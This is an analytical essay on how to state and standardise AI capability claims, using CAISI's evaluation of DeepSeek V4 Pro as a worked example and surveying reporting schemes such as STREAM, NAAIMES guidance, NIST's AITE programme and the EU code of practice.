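A claim about a model's capability must specify the exact system and version tested, the tester's form of access, and the state of the safeguards. It must also state the task, what counts as success, and how reliably the model succeeds. "The model can find security flaws" doesn't specify which flaws, in what software, what counts as finding one, or whether the model succeeds nine times in ten or once in fifty. The claim must also give the tools and budget, and describe the effort made to elicit the capability, including which prompts and settings the tester tried before choosing the final ones.

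The other four parts help readers interpret the result. A success rate of 40% is impressive if trained people score 10% and poor if they score 95%, so the statement needs a human comparison. It also needs an assumed user, because a novice with a free account and a criminal group with rented chips will get different results from the same model. A margin of uncertainty shows how much the result might change if the test were repeated. The date matters because people find better prompts after a model's release and the best available models improve.

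People who define capability differently disagree about which conditions count, but they could all use this form because it records the conditions without requiring them to agree.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro as a worked example

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, describes its methods in considerable detail but includes only part of what shared tests would have to specify.

| Part | What CAISI states | What CAISI leaves out |
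|---|---|---|
| System and version | DeepSeek V4 Pro at maximum reasoning | The source of the weights and their numerical precision |
| Form of access | CAISI ran the weights on cloud-based H200 and B200 chips | How it reached the closed models |
| Safeguards | Nothing | Whether the closed models had their filters on |
| Task | Nine named benchmarks in five domains | The names of the other seven benchmarks behind its trend lines |
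| Success rule | Percentage of tasks solved | How partial success on PortBench counts |
| Reliability | One average per benchmark | The number of attempts and how much they varied |
| Tools and budget | A standard agent, with 1 million or 500,000 weighted tokens on three benchmarks | Any time limit |
| Elicitation effort | DeepSeek's recommended settings, and a check against one published result | Whether CAISI tried other prompts or further training |
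| Human comparison | Nothing | How people score on the same tasks |
| Assumed user | Nothing | Whose use of the model the tests represent |
| Uncertainty | 800 points, plus or minus 28 | Margins for the separate benchmarks and for the eight-month lag |
| Date | Tests in April 2026; text published on 1 May and updated on 2 May | What changed in the update |

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 filled some of these gaps. It gives standard errors for DeepSeek V4 Pro, including 5.4 points on its PortBench score of 43.8%. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, with a standard error of 4.5 points. The 2.1-point difference has a standard error of √(5.4² + 4.5²), or about 7 points, so the test can't show which of the two is better at translating programs. GPT-5.5's 34-point lead is far too large to be due to chance.

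The July report probably also answers the question about filters for one closed model, GPT-5.5. The model's scores match those from May, allowing for rounding, on all eight benchmarks that appear in both tables, so CAISI very likely reused the May results. In July it listed GPT-5.5 as having its filters switched off. If CAISI did reuse the results, it ran GPT-5.5's mathematics tests before GLM-5.2 came out in June, and so may have run them without the Z.ai prompt that raised mathematics scores. A statement of elicitation effort for each model would save readers from having to work this out by comparing tables.

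According to the July report, a PortBench score is the maximum percentage of hidden test cases that a translated program passes. The May table describes every score as a percentage of tasks solved, though CAISI mentions elsewhere on the page that PortBench has continuous scoring. A model could score 44% by passing 44% of the test cases for every program, without producing one complete translation. CAISI doesn't explain what it takes the maximum over. If it is the best of several attempts, the score is less informative about what a user would get from a single attempt.

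With these additions, a statement about one of the nine benchmarks would read:

In CAISI's April 2026 tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 43.8% of PortBench's hidden test cases (standard error 5.4 points) when translating command-line programs into other programming languages. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on cloud servers at maximum reasoning, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, in a standard agent limited to one million weighted tokens. CAISI added no filters and did not remove the model's trained refusals. It did not report a human score, the number of attempts, or what kind of user it assumed.

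This is harder to quote than "eight months behind", but a laboratory with access to PortBench could try to reproduce it.

### A policy sentence that two laboratories could test

Suppose a law requires outside testing for "models as capable as the frontier". Two competent laboratories could disagree about almost any strong model, because the phrase doesn't specify the skill, the date or how close to the best model counts as equal. A version they could test, with invented numbers, might read:

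> During 2027, a model is at the frontier in computer security if it solves at least 65% of the 400 tasks in version 1 of the agreed suite. This threshold is five points below the best score any publicly available model had reached by 31 December 2026. The laboratory tests the exact version the developer plans to release, with filters off, in the agreed agent, with up to 10 million output tokens per attempt. The model attempts each task five times, and the laboratory averages the results. An attempt succeeds if the checking program accepts the answer and a reviewer finds no cheating.

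Even with identical methods, the two laboratories would get slightly different scores, because a model doesn't behave the same way every time. Each laboratory makes 2,000 attempts at the same tasks, so this variation gives its score a standard error of at most √(0.25 / 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. If the model's long-run average on these tasks is exactly at the 65% threshold, the laboratories will reach opposite verdicts about half the time. If the average is one point away from the threshold, they will disagree up to 30% of the time. At two points they will disagree about 7% of the time, and at three points less than 1%.

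The rule therefore needs a procedure for close cases. The simplest is to pool all 4,000 attempts whenever the laboratories' verdicts differ. This gives a single verdict, though it may still be wrong when the model is very near the line. The laboratories should also test a reference model first. If both set-ups are correct, their scores should differ by more than about three points only one time in twenty, so a larger difference suggests a fault in one of them.

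A shared test specification needs an extra clause for open-weight models, because users can retrain these models to stop refusing requests. If two laboratories each did this by their own method, they would be testing different models. To avoid this, one laboratory could do the retraining and give the other a copy of the altered weights.

A government worried about a particular kind of attack could replace the comparison with the best model by a fixed level of skill.

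### What existing schemes supply

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a complete reporting form. It proposes 28 criteria for judging how well a developer reports its tests of a model's dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. A report should state the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also compare the model with people or explain why it doesn't, and describe the type of attacker the test considers. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

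Under the standard, developers should also state which scores would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a capability, and whether they decided this before running the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only a reason for further testing.

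McCaslin and colleagues also show why a benchmark's name isn't enough to specify a test. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a published set of questions about laboratory protocols, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended answers. That made the test harder and more realistic, but the scores were no longer comparable with those from the original. STREAM would require a developer to describe such a change, but it would not prevent the use of a bad test, since it assesses only the reporting.

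The conceptual framework by Carro and colleagues covers evaluations in any field. It separates the system's fixed identity, such as its version and parameters, from its operating conditions, such as tools, settings and token limits. It also addresses who decides whether an answer is right. Carro and colleagues note that when one AI model grades another, the grader ideally shouldn't come from the same family, because models tend to favour answers like their own. The framework describes what evaluations contain without setting a minimum, so it can help someone write a capability statement but can't show that one is inadequate.

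Two government documents cover how to run the tests. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

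NAAIMES allows different prompts for different models when testers want to measure each model's best performance, provided they score every answer by the same rules. To avoid testing models on the questions used to tune their prompts, testers should divide the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result.

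The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for small benchmarks. OTIS-AIME 2025, one of CAISI's mathematics tests, has 30 problems, so the final set would contain six to nine. A single mistake would then lower the score by 11 to 17 percentage points. A tester who wants to tune prompts for such a test would do better to use similar problems from elsewhere.

The glossary in the NAAIMES document shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. More importantly, the institutes have so far agreed most fully about the simplest kind of test. The document leaves out tests of propensity, studies of human uplift, the interpretation of results and full guidance on agents. PortBench and the security challenges, two of the three tests on which DeepSeek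 V4 Pro fell furthest behind, are agent tests.

Frontier Model Forum guidance is more helpful on the assumed user and the human comparison. It describes three kinds of assessment, which support different claims. A relative assessment checks whether a new model is weaker than one its developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts think currently stops attackers, often against the performance of human specialists. A threat simulation has people or models attempt a large part of a realistic attack, sometimes comparing novices with and without access to the model. The Forum admits that developers may run and score the same benchmarks inconsistently, which makes relative assessments across companies less reliable.

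The European code of practice has more force because it commits the companies that sign it. According to NAAIMES, the code's third appendix on safety and security requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result must come from the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, it must hold outside the test, and others must be able to repeat it. If a signatory published all twelve parts of a capability statement, it would be much easier to check whether its evaluations meet these requirements.

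National institutes have also tested models together, in joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. A third exercise, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested agents on fraud, computer security and leaks of sensitive information. In February 2026, MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reported agreement on principles of reproducibility, transparency and clear objectives. The institutes had not settled how to test whole systems, as opposed to models. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still preparing to release the weights, so institutes can pool their work before an irreversible release.

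| Scheme | Stage reached | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Version 1, August 2025 | Its designers tried the scoring on existing reports |
| Carro and colleagues' framework | Research paper, 2025 | Applied by its designers to three papers |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026; comments closed on 31 March | NAAIMES built on the draft and still linked to it in July |
| NAAIMES guidance | First document, July 2026 | Voluntary; guidance on agents is to follow |
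| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Published report | Describes emerging practice among its members |
| EU code of practice | In use | Commits the companies that sign it |
| Joint testing | Three network exercises and the Kimi K3 assessment | Limited to the institutes that take part |

Evidence that developers have adopted STREAM is harder to find. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with the standard, but all three reports came out before the standard did.

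### What shared tests need

A common form would make results easier to compare, but two laboratories using different tests could still reach different conclusions. Everyone would first have to agree on a test suite and fix it in advance. NAAIMES describes preregistration, in which testers agree on the experiments and review a draft report before they start work on the model. CAISI fixed its suite in advance for DeepSeek V4 Pro but had changed it by July. A shared suite should stay the same for a stated period, such as a year, and each change should get a new version number.

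Some test questions must stay hidden from developers. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that works this way, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, outside organisations supply a task and unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST runs them all with the same scoring. NIST posts every result with the submitting organisation's name, so a developer can't withhold a bad score after taking part.

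AITE has only three tasks so far: controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking variations in human genes and recognising public-safety emergencies in images. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports NIST's warning that results on so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere. The design would suit tests of hacking or programming if outside inspectors could also read a random sample of the hidden questions and check the answers. As a smaller step, STREAM suggests that developers publish at least one example and say whether it is typical of the test.

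Test budgets can be made equal in tokens or in money. CAISI compared what DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model with a similar overall rating, cost on problems that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A comparison at equal token limits could therefore favour either model for a user with a fixed sum to spend. Testers should set one limit in tokens and also report the cost, so readers can use whichever measure suits their purpose.

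The suite must cover both open and closed models. If participation is voluntary, developers of closed models have an advantage because they can decline when they expect a poor result, while anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. Governments could reduce this advantage by buying only models that have a result on the suite. Testing a closed model through its developer's service also reveals the hidden questions to the developer, so testers need either a sealed installation of the model or a supply of fresh questions.

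A test also has to be replaced once its scores no longer distinguish the best models. In May, all four models in CAISI's table scored at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks. The organisers could decide in advance to retire a test when, say, models from three developers pass 90%. They should then run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether 60% on the new test was better or worse than 95% on the old one. CAISI keeps some continuity by including older benchmark results when fitting its scale.

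### Objections to standardisation

Researchers still disagree about how to measure capability, so a standard could lock in today's mistakes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in 2026 and withdrew the recommendation within months, so a law that named the benchmark would have quickly become outdated. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise STREAM for this reason. The risk is much greater for a standard that prescribes particular tests than for one that prescribes what testers must disclose. A test's budget and success rule will be worth reporting whichever benchmarks replace the current ones.

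NAAIMES warns that automatic scoring pushes testers towards abilities that a machine can easily mark. A shared suite could strengthen that pressure, because developers would have a reason to work on the abilities it covers. Testers can reduce this problem by having people check a sample of the automatic scores and by keeping some money for slower studies that use human judges or participants.

Mixing public questions with audited hidden ones partly addresses critics' complaints that developers train on public tests and that nobody can check secret ones. If the organisers also publish each hidden set when they retire it, outsiders can check old results, though they still have to trust the auditors about current ones. STREAM uses a similar compromise for information that could help someone make a weapon. The developer shows the information to an independent body, which confirms in the public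 report that it has seen it.

The people who run the tests have interests too. CAISI's areas of focus include supporting the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). It says it will continue to advocate for US interests in the international network (CAISI, 2026). The network has no Chinese member, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum's members are developers who would have to pass the tests.

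A neutral tester probably doesn't exist, so organisers can divide the work among bodies with different interests. One could write the questions, another run the models and a third audit the results. Chinese and American laboratories could each write half of a test suite, and a large difference between a model's scores on the two halves would be a reason to examine the questions. Open-weight models are the easiest to start with, because every laboratory can test the same weights.

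The last objection is that an agreed vocabulary may hide disagreements about values. Someone had to choose computer security over biology and a margin of five points over two or ten when writing the invented rule for frontier models, even though the rule looks technical. NAAIMES gives a more ordinary example of two employers using AI to screen job applicants, where one may care most about not missing a strong candidate and the other about rejecting weak ones. They could agree about every error each system makes and still prefer different systems.

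If a single word such as "frontier" or "dangerous" stood for both a measurement and the decision based on it, shared terms would hide the choice of how much risk to tolerate. Recording them separately makes that choice visible. Two governments could accept the same score of 67% for a model, but one could require extra safeguards at scores of 60% or higher and the other at 80% or higher, and each could publish its reasons for tolerating more or less risk.
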